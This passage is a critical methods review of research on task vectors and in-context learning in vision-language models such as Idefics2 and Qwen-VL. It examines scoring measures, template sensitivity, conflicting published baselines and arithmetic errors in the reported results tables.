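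Reporting both how often the model names any capital and how often that capital is correct would separate these effects. For example, a score of 40 percent could mean that the model names a capital for every flag and is right 40 percent of the time, or that it names a capital for half the flags and is right for 80 percent of those. In the second case, the vector often fails to make the model attempt the task, but the model usually succeeds when it does attempt it.

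With two-choice questions, the first token is the whole answer. In the flower and bird tests, Huang and colleagues always put a demonstration with the answer "A" before one with the answer "B", and the correct answer to the query was equally likely to be "A" or "B". Copying the answer from the last demonstration would therefore score no better than guessing.

Open-ended answers need a different measure. When Luo and colleagues inserted a second task that conflicted with the prompt, GPT-4o judged the answers without seeing the pictures. The figures below show the proportion of answers it counted as addressing the second task, including cases where the model had been given no sign of that task.

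| Setting | No second task given | Second task in system prompt | Second task inserted as a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Syntax | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Creative | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| Factual | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

The first column gives the rate of apparent successes without any intervention. Some may be errors by the judge, which people could check by rating a sample of the answers, and others may be answers that happen to suit both questions. Subtracting this no-intervention rate reduces the vector's result from 36 to 26 percentage points in the semantic setting and from 42 to 27 in the factual one, which are still clear effects. But the system prompt did no better than leaving the second task out in three of the four settings, so the vector's advantage over it there is weak evidence of how the vector compares with a good written instruction.

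Another problem with image models is that mean squared error favours intermediate colours when the correct colour is uncertain. Hojel and colleagues used this measure after VQGAN had turned the model's codes into pixels. If a pixel's true value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a model that guesses one of them has an average squared error of 0.5, while a model that always outputs 0.5 has an error of 0.25, even though 0.5 is never correct.

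The search for positions also used a pixel loss, while one-shot prompting was not tuned this way. Hojel and colleagues found their method's results sometimes muted or blurry and suggest that this loss may be the cause. Part of the 27 percent reduction in colorization error could therefore come from more muted colours. The unchanged grey query would be a useful baseline. Scoring the codes before decoding, as the researchers propose, would also be useful.

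### How much the template matters

A vector that carries a task should still work when the labels around the examples change. The table shows, for each task, how the accuracy of inserted vectors on image queries changed when Luo and colleagues switched Idefics2 to its developers' template.

| Task | Image examples, Q and A | Image examples, User and Assistant | Text examples, Q and A | Text examples, User and Assistant |
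|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Currency | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Scientific name | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Young | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Colour | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Flavour | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

With the second template, the vector from text examples improved slightly on every task. The vector from image examples got much better on capitals but almost stopped working on currencies, colours and flavours. Excluding capitals, its average fell from 0.26 to 0.11. Image examples therefore appear to produce a usable vector for food colours with the first template, where 0.39 is well above the 0.24 for the most common answer, but not with the second.

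With the image demonstrations in the prompt, average accuracy was nearly the same in both templates, at 0.43 in the first and 0.44 in the second. The model could evidently still use the demonstrations, but the state at the chosen layer and token no longer captured what it had learned from them. The best layer may have moved, or the information may have reached the answer by another route. Searching for the layer again in each template would test the first explanation. A stricter test would extract the vector in one template and insert it in the other.

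### Published baselines that disagree

Two studies of Qwen-VL on OK-VQA report different results for how well demonstrations work. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent.

| Method | Huang and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 58.6 | 57.76 |
| Four demonstrations | 62.0 | 54.62 |
| Function vector | 59.0 | 52.78 |
| MTV | 62.0 | 60.51 |
| STV | – | 61.94 |

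Four demonstrations raised accuracy by 3.4 points in one study and lowered it by 3.1 in the other. The two four-shot scores differ by 7.4 points, about ten times the sampling error of either. STV is 7.3 points ahead of one four-shot score and level with the other, so its apparent advantage depends on which score is used as the baseline.

The choice of demonstrations or the wording of the prompt could explain the gap. Huang and colleagues also limited answers to 10 tokens, while Ma and colleagues generally allowed 20. With a higher limit, the model can add words after a correct answer, and the answer can then fail under strict scoring. Running both prompts in the same code would show which difference matters.

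Some of the other baselines appear to be mislabeled copies. Ma and colleagues list 82.8 percent on flowers and 88.7 percent on birds as Idefics2's scores without demonstrations, but Huang and colleagues report these as one-shot scores. STV's gains on these datasets are therefore over a prompt with demonstrations, not over the query alone.

The VizWiz results contain a similar error. Ma and colleagues give 49.8 percent for Qwen-VL with 32 demonstrations, the same score Huang and colleagues report for 25. The score almost certainly comes from using 25, because 32 demonstration images and a query image do not fit in the model's context.

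The averages in STV's main table contain errors as well. Its scores for Qwen-VL give

(58.30 + 61.94 + 80.45 + 81.51 + 82.33) / 5 = 72.91

but the table prints 72.11. Seven of the table's 16 averages do not match their rows, and six of those are off by exactly 0.80. An error of four points in a single score would produce that difference, so the mistake could lie in the individual scores instead of the averages. The errors do not flatter STV, since its lead over MTV is larger with the recalculated averages.

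Hojel and colleagues also give two values for one baseline. The one-shot error on dark photographs is 0.685 in their main results and 0.6 in a later comparison. The patched model's error is 0.458 in both places, so patching lowers the error by either 0.227 or 0.142, depending on which baseline is correct.
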